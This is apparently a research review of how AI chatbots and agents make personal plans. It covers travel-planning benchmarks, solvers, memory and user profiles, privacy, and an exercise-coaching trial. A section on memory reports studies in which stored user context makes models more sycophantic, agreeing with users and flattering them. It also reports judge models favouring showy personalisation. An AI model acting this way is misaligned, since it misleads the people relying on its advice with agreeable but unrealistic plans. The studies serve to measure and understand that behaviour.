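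$$x_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,24, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{24} x_i = 25$$

These conditions can't all hold, so the solver would report a conflict between the number of sessions and the exam date. The chatbot could then suggest dropping a session or moving the exam. Without the solver, a language model might write a tidy timetable of 25 sessions that puts two on the same evening, without flagging the clash.

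Hao and colleagues' method produced valid plans for up to 93.9% of the TravelPlanner test requests. They also tested it on two small sets of impossible requests, 51 in all. The changes it suggested made an average of 81.6% of the requests in one set and 91.7% in the other solvable.

The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions it receives. If the nurse doesn't mention her shifts, the solver could return a timetable that meets every stated condition but puts statistics in the middle of a late shift. The language model can also translate a condition wrongly. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that in some systems the language model only fills in a form for a separate planning program, which still handles a fixed set of constraints. A wish to stay near a playground has no effect if the form has no box for it. *ROAM* (2026) accommodates more of these wishes by having the language model define what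 the traveller would like, while an optimiser makes sure that the itinerary is possible.

### Nine checks on one plan

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language model agents, all with the same search tools, on 800 trip requests. A valid plan exists for 533. The other 267 are impossible because a named place doesn't exist, there is no direct flight or the budget is too low. One impossible request was for three days in Fort-de-France, travelling from Addis Ababa, for a "disabled traveler, foodie, and photography", with a budget of $8,400. No direct flight connected the two cities.

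The researchers invented all 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in the database, which let them check plans entirely with rules instead of an AI judge. For each solvable request, they also supplied a reference plan that passes every check, so an agent never failed because the checks were impossible to meet. Fifteen reviewers, five of them from the travel industry, rated these plans 4.25 out of 5 on average for realism and whether a traveller could follow them.

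A plan counted as fully correct only if it passed every check that applied to it. GPT-5.6, the best agent, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The next best, Kimi-K2.5, did so for 17.1%, the median agent for 6.6% and the worst for none. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 and the median agent passed each check when it applied.

| Check | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2-Thinking (median) |
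|---|---|---|
| Includes everything the request named | 87.2% | 57.4% |
| Uses only flights, hotels and places that exist | 94.9% | 86.9% |
| Meets the traveller's unstated needs | 46.3% | 25.1% |
| Goes to the right city, on single-city trips | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Covers every city, on longer trips | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| Stays within the budget | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Recognises whether the trip is possible | 95.6% | 88.1% |
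| Visits attractions when they are open, for long enough | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| Leaves enough time to get from one stop to the next | 86.7% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.6 met unstated needs on only 46.3% of the requests that had any, but it passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. Missing unstated needs was one of the two most common failures for all 15 agents.

Looking up a fact didn't guarantee that the agent used it well. The agents had a free tool that gave the exact minimum travel time required by the travel-time check. Qwen3-Next used the tool on 95.6% of requests, more than any other agent, and still failed the check 93.8% of the time. Using more tokens didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per request, while Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 and got 2.6% of the solvable requests fully right.

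The agents did better at recognising impossible trips. GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of them and gave the correct reason. But its instructions listed the three possible reasons, and a real person's plan can be impossible for reasons that nobody has listed.

None of these agents used a solver. A solver could probably prevent most of the budget and timing errors, but it could not account for a need that nobody had given it as a constraint.

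### Where the unstated needs came from

Each request named up to three of 13 traveller types, such as people with children, people with pets or business travellers. The check on unstated needs didn't apply to the 15% of requests that named none. Qi and colleagues listed useful facilities for each type. For elderly travellers, the hotel list has lifts, grab bars, medical contacts and dietary breakfast options. The attraction list has wheelchair rental and places to rest, and the car list has driver assistance. A booking passes if it has at least one item from its list, although luxury hotels also need five stars. The plan must pass for each traveller type in every city where the group stays.

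So the request states who is travelling, and the agent only has to work out which facilities that person might want. The instructions also stated that the score depended on these needs, and the search tools could filter by facility. Most people who ask a chatbot for a plan give it much less help. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a remark such as "my grandmother struggles with stairs" would be a harder test. The agents were also not allowed to ask the user questions, so the results can't show whether asking would have helped.

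A fixed list captures a real person's needs only roughly, so checking against it can accept unsuitable hotels and reject suitable ones. A hotel needs only one item on the list, so one without a lift meets the requirement for an elderly traveller if it caters for special diets at breakfast. Braille signs are enough for a disabled traveller, even one who can see and uses a wheelchair. A fit 75-year-old may need nothing on the list, yet an agent that finds her a quiet hotel near her daughter's house could fail the check.

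Qi and colleagues cite surveys showing that families, disabled people and the other groups have distinct concerns, but they acknowledge having no survey of how many people in each group need each facility. They describe the lists as "our operationalisation", chosen because a program can check them. An earlier version of the test treated some pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including elderly travellers with solo women and disabled travellers with nightlife enthusiasts. The researchers dropped those rules after noticing that they were stereotypes.

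The 46.3% also depends on how many bookings the check covers. A trip to two cities for two traveller types, with a hotel and an attraction in each city, requires eight separate judgements, and the plan fails if one of them is wrong. An agent that got each judgement right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 47% of the time (0.91 to the power of 8). GPT-5.6 may therefore choose a suitable hotel or attraction far more often than 46.3% of the time. This can't fully explain the low score, because the travel-time check also fails if a single journey is too tight, and GPT-5.6 passed that check 86.7% of the time.

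Qi and colleagues had people rate only the reference plans. Asking travellers to rate the agents' plans would help show how much the lists matter.

### Why it is hard to get everything right

As with the nurse's 35 study sessions, small chances of failure add up. If a plan has to pass nine independent checks and has a 90% chance of passing each, then:

$$P(\text{passes all nine}) = 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

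To pass all nine checks 90% of the time, an agent would need a 98.8% chance of passing each one. It can therefore improve a great deal on single checks while most of its finished plans still contain an error.

GPT-5.6's errors aren't independent. Multiplying its individual pass rates together, with an allowance for requests that named no traveller type, gives an overall pass rate of roughly 30%, but it achieved 46.2%. Its errors must tend to fall on the same trips, leaving more of the others error-free.

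An all-or-nothing score also treats minor and serious faults the same. A plan fails if one transfer is five minutes too short, just as it fails if it is built around a hotel that doesn't exist. A traveller who notices the short transfer can fix it quickly, so the 53.8% of solvable trips that GPT-5.6 got wrong were not all useless. A plan is harder to repair when changing one part forces changes to others.

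### When one booking decides the next

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the trips in *WorldTravel* so that each choice tightly limits others. Suppose a museum closes at 18:00, a thorough visit takes at least four hours, and tours start at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. Only the 14:00 tour leaves enough time, and choosing it limits when the traveller can have lunch, which limits the choice of restaurant. The researchers blocked some booking slots to make the trips harder, often leaving only one workable timetable.

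The test has 150 trips in five European cities, with an average of more than 15 conditions each. GPT-5.2, the best of ten models, wrote a workable timetable for 32.67% of the trips when it received the records as text, and for 19.33% when it had to read them from screenshots of booking pages. Five people with graduate-level education scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 trips. The models' average success rate fell from 36.3% on trips with six or seven timing conditions to 18.3% with eight or nine, and to 3.4% with ten or eleven.

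*WorldTravel* then took the 30 trips with the most fixed bookings and gave the models every opening hour, booking slot and travel time at the start. GPT-5.2 got 11 of the 30 right, the same number as without this information. It had the facts for the other 19 trips but failed to combine them. Solvers are good at combining such facts, but *WorldTravel* did not test one.

The nurse's timetable is much looser than this. She has to work around her shifts, the children's bedtimes and a couple of exam deadlines, but a session that doesn't fit on Tuesday can usually move to Thursday. A missing fact is probably a bigger danger to her plan than the model failing to combine the facts it has.

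### Requests that change and groups that disagree

Chen and colleagues' *Trip+*, the test in which simulated travellers clarify ambiguous requests, has 153 conversations, and the agent can read a profile of each traveller. In some conversations the budget or the size of the party changes, and in others bad weather or a closure disrupts the trip.

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually responded to a disruption correctly, by writing a revised itinerary (0.90 out of 1). The revisions scored lower, at 0.60 for meeting the new conditions and 0.77 for keeping what the traveller had already asked for. In conversations where the traveller's own needs kept changing, its score for keeping earlier requests fell to 0.71 by the fourth turn.

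Its itineraries were also tiring. Of the valid plans it wrote, 99% had a problem with pace, such as too little rest or rushed connections, and 97% tired out the simulated traveller. Those travellers were language models that read the itinerary and scored each activity, and language models don't feel physical fatigue. Because nearly every plan failed, these measures are also little help in telling a good plan from a bad one. Still, the plans were idealised in a familiar way, because they were possible on paper but suited only people with a great deal of energy.

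Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TravelEval* that an itinerary can meet every condition in the request and still zigzag across the city. They also found that as the number of preferences grew, agents tended to keep to the budget and drop the preferences. This may be because a budget is a single number that is easy to compare with a plan's total cost.

When several people travel together, their wishes can conflict, and an agent can't settle those conflicts by searching a database. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 650 trips for groups of two to six. Language models played the travellers, who revealed most of their wishes only if the agent addressed them directly. In 77.4% of the groups, at least two wishes conflicted. The agent could ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip, but either choice lowered its score.

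None of the nine models produced a valid plan more than 12% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, while no other model got beyond 31%. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the least satisfied traveller's score by the most satisfied traveller's, so a plan that scores 5 for one person and 10 for another gets 50%. The best model averaged 54.2%.

GPT-5.1 scored 85.2 out of 100, the second-highest score, when an AI judge rated the planning process, including how well the agent handled the conversation. But only 1% of its plans were valid. Cheng and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning, which the other leading models had, so the comparison between models isn't quite fair. Still, the gap between GPT-5.1's two results suggests that how well a planning conversation goes can be a poor guide to whether the plan is valid.

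The percentages from these tests aren't comparable because each test defines a valid plan differently. Cheng and colleagues report that the strongest models approach 80% on *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which uses real users' requests, including some the agent can't fulfil. An AI judge grades the conversations in that test, whereas a program checks the finished itineraries in TREK.

### Results from newer models

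Many of the models in these tests now have successors. *LifePlanner* (August 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and describes current models as "far from reliable on complex constrained planning". Larger models didn't always do better, and GPT-5.4 did no better than Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model.

*LiveGeo* (November 2026) reports results for some later models. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether a journey was possible consistently 97.1% of the time, but it passed most of the checks on the route itself only about 19% to 21% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max judged feasibility well and produced better routes. Kimi K3 used tools the most sparingly but passed most route checks only about 6% of the time.

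Qi and colleagues did not test Gemini models on TREK, or Claude models, which they could not use from their location. No published travel test appears to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 yet. Today's best agents may do considerably better than 46.2%, especially on timing and budgets, where GPT-5.6 was already strong.

### Goals with no database to check

A hotel in a database either has a lift or doesn't. Few of the facts that decide whether a career plan works have a record like that, and no test like TREK appears to exist for health or career plans. A program could still check parts of them:

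| Goal | What a program could check | What has no record to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an exam | Sessions against shifts, the exam date and the registration deadline | Whether the nurse can concentrate after a late shift |
| Getting fitter | Session lengths, and exercises that guidelines rule out for a diagnosis | Pain, motivation and how quickly this person improves |
| Paying off a debt | The sums, interest rates and payment dates | Future pay, surprise bills and spending habits |
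| Changing career | Course dates, entry requirements and advertised jobs | Whether an employer will hire this person |

Even partial checks could prevent some serious errors. A rule linking diagnoses to unsafe exercises would have stopped GPT-4o from recommending high-intensity training to the man with diabetic eye disease. If the exam board publishes its deadlines, a program could catch the latent failure in the nurse's plan, which omits the registration step.

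Writing rules for the last column is much harder. A developer could give every shift worker the same list of needs, as Qi and colleagues did for travellers, and a program could then check that each plan includes a rest day after a night shift. But the exercise specialists barely agreed on whether a plan suited a patient, so it isn't clear who would write the list.

A partial check could also give people too much confidence in a plan. If the chatbot tells the nurse it has checked her timetable, she may assume the workload is realistic too, even though the program compared only dates and times. The chatbot could avoid this by saying what it has and hasn't checked: "None of these sessions clashes with your rota, and registration is still open. I can't check whether five sessions a week is too many for you."

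## Memory and user profiles

The nurse's old conversations with the chatbot might show that she failed statistics last year, which no public database records. If she complained about the result at the time, the chatbot could bring it up when she asks for a study plan, even if she doesn't realise that it matters. Chatbots increasingly keep a *user profile*, a summary of the information they have stored about one person.

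### How a stored fact reaches the plan

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe an AI agent as a rule that gives a probability to each action it could take next. Personalisation adds one term to the rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s, h) \;\longrightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s, h, \hat{p}_u)$$

Here *a* is the next action, such as writing a line of the timetable; *s* is the situation, including the request; and *h* is what the agent has worked out so far. The new term, *p̂ᵤ*, is the agent's estimate of what user *u* prefers, based on past conversations and other data. If the estimate is wrong, a model can follow it perfectly and still write a plan that suits someone else instead of *u*.

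A fact about the nurse goes through four steps before it affects her plan:

1. The software records it. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". If the nurse mentioned her late shifts while asking for a quick dinner recipe, it would probably have saved nothing.
2. The software summarises what it has recorded. This saves space, but a summary might keep "works as a nurse" and lose the shifts.
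3. When she sends a request, the software picks out the stored facts that seem relevant. One common method selects the facts closest in meaning to the request. "Failed statistics" is close to a request for a study plan, but "has two young children" may not be.
4. The software adds the selected facts to the model's input, and the model uses them or doesn't.

| Failure | How it could happen to the nurse | Result |
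|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | She mentioned the failed paper in a temporary chat, which creates no memories | Equal time for every topic |
| Out of date | The profile has her rota from before she changed wards | Sessions during her new late shifts |
| Not retrieved | The search finds her questions about statistics but nothing about her children | Sessions at bedtime |
| Ignored | Her shifts are in the input, but the model writes the usual timetable | Sessions while she is at work |
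| Applied where it doesn't belong | She once asked for a revision plan for her sister | A plan for the wrong exam |

Google has found most of these faults in Gemini. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes "tunnel vision", in which someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Gemini may also suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or take concert tickets bought for a brother as evidence of the buyer's own taste. It can also treat an upcoming application deadline as past, which would be a serious mistake in an exam plan.

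An out-of-date memory can still be worth using, depending on what it is about. Take the earlier invented scores, where an evening plan is worth 10 to someone with free evenings and 1 to a shift worker, and the compromise of short daily sessions is worth 6 and 4. Suppose the profile records that the nurse has free evenings, and the chance that this is still true is q. The evening plan beats the compromise if:

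$$10q + 1(1-q) > 6q + 4(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

If the profile records late shifts instead, the alternative to the compromise is a plan with sessions on days off, worth 9 to a shift worker and 5 to someone with free evenings. This plan is better than the compromise whenever q is above one sixth, or about 17%. With these numbers, acting on an old record of a constraint is safer than acting on an old record of free time, because a plan made for a busy person still works fairly well for someone who has become less busy.

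The chatbot could also check whether a stored fact is still true, since confirming a fact is less work for the user than remembering to mention it. For example, it could ask, "In March you were working three late shifts a week. Is that still right?"

### What ChatGPT and Gemini keep

In 2025, ChatGPT began building memories from people's chat history without being asked, through a background process OpenAI calls dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a stronger version, launched in June 2026, that also updates memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

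Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and *custom instructions* (standing directions the user writes). According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it doesn't search past chats for every answer. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and a list of sources may appear below an answer, but either may be incomplete.

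An update in May 2026 made ChatGPT's default model rely more on this material. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the update also cut unnecessary follow-up questions on casual requests for advice. That works well if the profile contains the facts a plan needs, but if it doesn't, ChatGPT may write the plan without asking for them.

Gemini can also use past chats, a feature that reached free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Another feature, Personal Intelligence, searches the user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and Google searches. Woodward (2026) explains in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that these connections are off until the user turns them on. People's emails and photos often far exceed the million tokens that Gemini 3 can take in at once,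 so the software has to select from them. In August 2026, Google still excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from Personal Intelligence. People who switch from another assistant can also import their memories and chat history, as Sanglaji (2026) explains in *Make the switch*.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The 2026 system still fails about a quarter of the tests where the right answer depends on how much time has passed.

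OpenAI also published two answers to a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested the Marina Bay waterfront, Chinatown and a choice of gardens or beach. With memory of a user who likes wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, it added a day at the wildlife parks, allowed for breaks from the heat and warned that hawker centres might not suit someone who dislikes cramped seating.

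The second plan is more personal, but parts of it are still idealised. It fills one day with two wildlife parks and a night safari that opens at 6 pm, then starts the next day with an early-morning walk. ChatGPT also ends by asking for the exact free dates and whether the hotel is fixed, so even with memory it needed more facts to write a day-by-day plan. OpenAI chose this example to promote the feature, so it is not evidence of how much memory usually helps.

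### Remembering a preference and following it

Early tests mostly checked whether models forgot preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested ten models on requests that came after the user had mentioned a preference in a long conversation. Without a reminder, the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time once the conversation passed ten turns. Those models are now old, but *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models did worse as conversations grew longer and as people expressed their preferences less directly. For example, "I can't do Thursdays" is easier to follow than a string of complaints about Thursday shifts.

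More recent tests also check whether models apply preferences when they shouldn't. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by how much they should affect an answer. A user's liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather. It might be worth considering in a restaurant order, but being vegetarian should decide the order. For the nurse's timetable, her late shifts should matter most, her liking for podcasts could help, and her taste in food should make no difference.

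Some of the trouble starts with what the memory system retrieves. In *OP-Bench* (2026), memory systems tended to return stored information even when none of it was relevant, and the models then gave it too much attention.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a stored preference applies. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the first situation they can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the second their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn.

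Eight models first chose from four written replies and then, in a separate test, wrote their own answers. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Right in both situations, choosing a reply | Right in both situations, writing an answer | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
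| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap coffee when picking from four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Models may set a preference aside more easily when they see the alternative written down. A stricter instruction, which included a reminder that a preference can be true without being relevant, helped somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers 54.0% of the time and got both right 26.8% of the time.

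The low scores in the middle column probably overstate the problem. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn, so the answer marked "wrong" may be defensible. An AI judge marked the written answers, and the researchers excluded pairs where an answer offered one choice for each situation, though a user might find such an answer useful. *PairPref* also concerns tastes more than constraints such as the nurse's late shifts, which a model can correctly apply to her timetable every time until her rota changes.

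### When people judge answers about themselves

All of these benchmarks fix in advance when a memory should matter. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead uses judgements from the users themselves, who compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers in a pair, one with nine of the user's memories in its input and one with none. The instructions for using the memories varied. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

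| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers with memory more often than those without, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory 59.5% of the time. The models therefore differed in how well they used memory, even though the overall result was a tie.

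These percentages don't describe everyday use. For each person, the researchers kept only the 15 of 100 questions where memory had changed the answer most, so subtle uses of memory are underrepresented. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Nobody acted on the answers, so a participant could have rejected one that would have worked better for them.

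Models used as judges favoured visible personalisation more than the people concerned did. Among the pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, with access to the same memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and a reward model chose it 81.1% of the time. A developer who trained a chatbot on either model's judgements could therefore teach it to mention the nurse's children in every answer.

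### A trial of personalised relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The 992 people in the analysis had first completed a survey about their personality, work, health, values and recent life events, which typically took 26 minutes. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three chatbots. One received a summary of the person's survey answers, another received summaries of their earlier sessions, and the third received neither.

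People noticed the personalisation. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to know them and whether its answers felt generic, the memory group rated it 0.67 standard deviations more personal than the group without personalisation did, and the survey group 0.79 more. But neither group rated its chatbot more useful, competent or appropriate. Ratings for usefulness and competence rose in all three groups over the five days, so people seem to have valued the chatbot more as they got used to it, whether or not it had information about them.

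After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to have too much information about them too soon. This could explain the survey group's result, but the memory group's chatbot had no information about its users from earlier sessions.

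A better explanation, given in a footnote to the paper, is that both personalised chatbots had different instructions from the third. Their instructions said that "very few of your responses should be generic", and a chatbot trying to follow that with no information may have given awkward advice. As printed in the paper, their instructions also told the model to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising, which the third chatbot's did not. The survey group's willingness later rose faster than that of the group without personalisation, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day.

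Personal facts may still improve plans despite this result. The people without a personalised chatbot could describe their situation during a long conversation, so all three chatbots had personal facts to use. A one-line planning request gives the model far fewer, so stored facts could make a much bigger difference there.

A plan also depends more on personal facts than general advice does. Advice about showing appreciation to a friend may be sensible for nearly anyone, but a timetable that clashes with the nurse's shifts is no use to her. Each day of the trial had its own topic, so what someone said about forgiveness on Thursday might have had little bearing on Friday's conversation. Friday's task came closest to a planning request, because people planned a difficult conversation they needed to have, but the researchers didn't follow up on whether those conversations took place or went well.

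The trial shows that people can feel known without finding the advice more useful. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people made better choices without feeling more understood, so feeling understood is a poor measure of whether a plan fits.

### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them *sycophancy*. If memory increases this tendency, a chatbot may also be more likely to accept an unrealistic timetable.

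Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 US college students, who averaged 90 messages each. They then tested five models' personal advice with and without this material, using a test based on posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. An AI judge checked whether each answer suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

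When the input included a memory profile of the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers became 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4's 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini's 16%. GPT-5.1's did not change significantly. Llama 4 Scout's answers became 25% more agreeable when the input included the student's conversations, but not when it included a profile. They also became 15% more agreeable when the input included invented conversations unrelated to the student, so some of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the input rather than from information about the student.

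Those models have newer successors, and the result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. But the way software stores memories could make it worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models that used memory systems than in models that received the old conversations instead. The step that extracts memories from conversations added substantially to the sycophancy.

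The excess agreement could come from what a summary leaves out. If the nurse said in old conversations that she was determined to pass and also that she had missed sessions, a summary might keep only "determined to pass the exam this year". A model that reads only the summary has less reason to doubt her timetable. For planning, a record of what she completed last time would be more useful than a record of her goals.

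### Privacy and regret

In the DeepMind trial, neither personalised group regretted sharing information significantly more than the group without personalisation (the differences were 0.13 standard deviations for the survey and 0.08 for memory). This result doesn't support a figure caption in the paper, which suggests that the survey may increase regret. The participants had volunteered for a study that promised to keep their data confidential and later delete it, so somebody who finds an old health problem mentioned in a travel plan may feel differently.

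Memory may also lead people to share more without noticing. By an automated count, disclosures rose faster over the five days in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, although both groups described their conversations as equally intimate. The difference in average counts was small (3.34 against 3.04) and could be due to chance.

To remove the failed exam from ChatGPT's memory, the nurse has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she mentioned it, then check the memory summary, her files and any connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and turning memory off doesn't delete her past chats. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train its models unless the user switches that off.

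Google doesn't train Gemini directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but Venkatachary says it does train on prompts and answers, and on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce them. If Gemini uses an email about the nurse's rota in a plan, a shortened form of that email could therefore be used in training. Woodward writes that Google first takes steps to filter or obscure personal data.

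Protecting privacy can also make a plan less safe. Gemini aims not to make assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user raises them. That spares people an unwelcome reminder of a diagnosis when they ask about holidays. But the man with diabetic eye disease needs the chatbot to consider his diagnosis when he asks for an exercise plan, even if he doesn't mention his eyes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found many such cases among ChatGPT users. A chatbot could ask everyone who wants an exercise plan whether they have a condition that affects their eyes, heart or joints, which would not reveal what it has stored.

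## Making and revising the plan with the user

In week one, the nurse doesn't yet know that she will be too tired to study in week four, so no stored profile can record it. A chatbot that writes a single plan has to guess how the later weeks will go. Some newer systems instead draft a short plan, let the user change it, and revise it after seeing what the user did. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an iPhone app of this kind for people who want to exercise more.

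### How Bloom makes a plan

Bloom's chatbot, Beebo, runs on GPT-4o and follows a coaching programme that Stanford researchers developed for counselling people by phone. It works in weekly rounds:

1. Beebo asks about the person's motivation, long-term goals, past attempts, obstacles, resources and preferences. A separate prompt decides when Beebo has covered a topic and can move on.
2. Beebo calls a function that writes the week's plan as structured data. Each entry has a type of activity, an intensity, a length and a time, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 am on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.
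3. The user edits the plan on the screen or asks Beebo to change it. If the plan looks too ambitious, Beebo suggests cutting it back. They then discuss what might get in the way and arrange the next check-in.
4. During the week, the app collects workouts from the user's Apple Watch. It sends a message 15 minutes after each planned session, and the user can reschedule a session they missed.
5. At the check-in, Beebo goes over the week with the user. If they completed the plan, it may suggest doing slightly more. If they didn't, it returns to the obstacles and suggests easier activities or different times.

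The app stores the plan as data, not just as text in a chat, so it can match each workout to a planned session and count how many the person completed. A study app that did the same for the nurse could record that she completed three of five sessions in week one, then plan three for week two.

Some of Bloom's users described revisions that no first draft could have included. When it rained, one user worked out with Beebo that she could walk around a shopping mall. But Beebo made mistakes when it edited plans, and sometimes promised to fix a problem later, which it couldn't do.

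### What happened in the trial

Jörke and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people to use Bloom or a comparison app for four weeks in May and June 2025. The comparison app also had weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed sessions, but no language model. Its users answered Beebo's questions in a text box, then built their own plans from a menu.

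| | Bloom (26 people) | Comparison app (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the guideline of 150 minutes a week before the study | 31% | 41% |
| Met it during the study | 74% | 71% |
| Share of planned exercise time completed | 87% | 83% |
| Different activities in a weekly plan | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Changes to the plan per week | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, but Bloom's users didn't clearly do better than the others. Their daily steps rose by about 690 less than the other group's, then held up better from week to week. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, which Jörke and colleagues estimate would take hundreds of participants to detect.

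The rise in both groups isn't good evidence that the apps worked either, since there was no comparison group without an app. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers paid them between $126 and $250. The comparison months also ran from late winter into spring, so better weather may have helped.

The trial tested what a language model adds to weekly planning. Both groups made a new plan every week, so it can't show whether a revised plan works better than a single answer. In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited the plans, reminders and garden, not the chat, with keeping them going. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses Bloom to question the common assumption that people fail to exercise mainly because they lack accurate advice.

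The gap between completing 87% and 83% of planned exercise is small enough that it could be due to chance. These percentages also depend on how much exercise people planned, since a lighter week is easier to complete. One user complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work".

Bloom's users did change their attitudes more. Their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 in the other group. The researchers did not test the survey results for significance. They suggest that such changes may lead to lasting habits, but the four-week study was too short to tell.

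### Tying an action to a cue

A plan can specify when the nurse should study and still leave her to decide each evening whether to start. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed *implementation intentions* for this problem, which are plans of the form "If situation Y arises, then I will do Z." For example, the nurse could replace the goal "I'll work on statistics this week" with "If the children are asleep on Tuesday, then I'll do ten practice questions at the kitchen table," which ties the work to a cue. A contingency can have the same form, but its cue is a setback rather than an ordinary part of the evening.

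*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that may make these plans work. The person notices the cue more quickly, and a strong mental link forms between the cue and the action. The nurse would then rely less on making a new decision when she is tired.

The same paper cites a review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found that if-then plans improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, about 74% of people with such a plan would do better than the average person without one. Most of the comparison groups had already set a goal, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from having one.

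Other reviews found smaller effects. Breitwieser and Reinelt's *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies. For health behaviour, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites estimates of 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. If-then plans probably help, but less than people's own reports suggest.

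### Five chatbots for setting a goal

People often write weak if-then plans on their own, so a chatbot might help by asking for the missing parts. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people in the UK choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and write an if-then plan for it. Each person used one of five chatbots.

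| What the chatbot did | Goal specificity (0–4) | Quality of if-then plan (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the principles, then took the person's answers | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Asked for one part at a time, from a script | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
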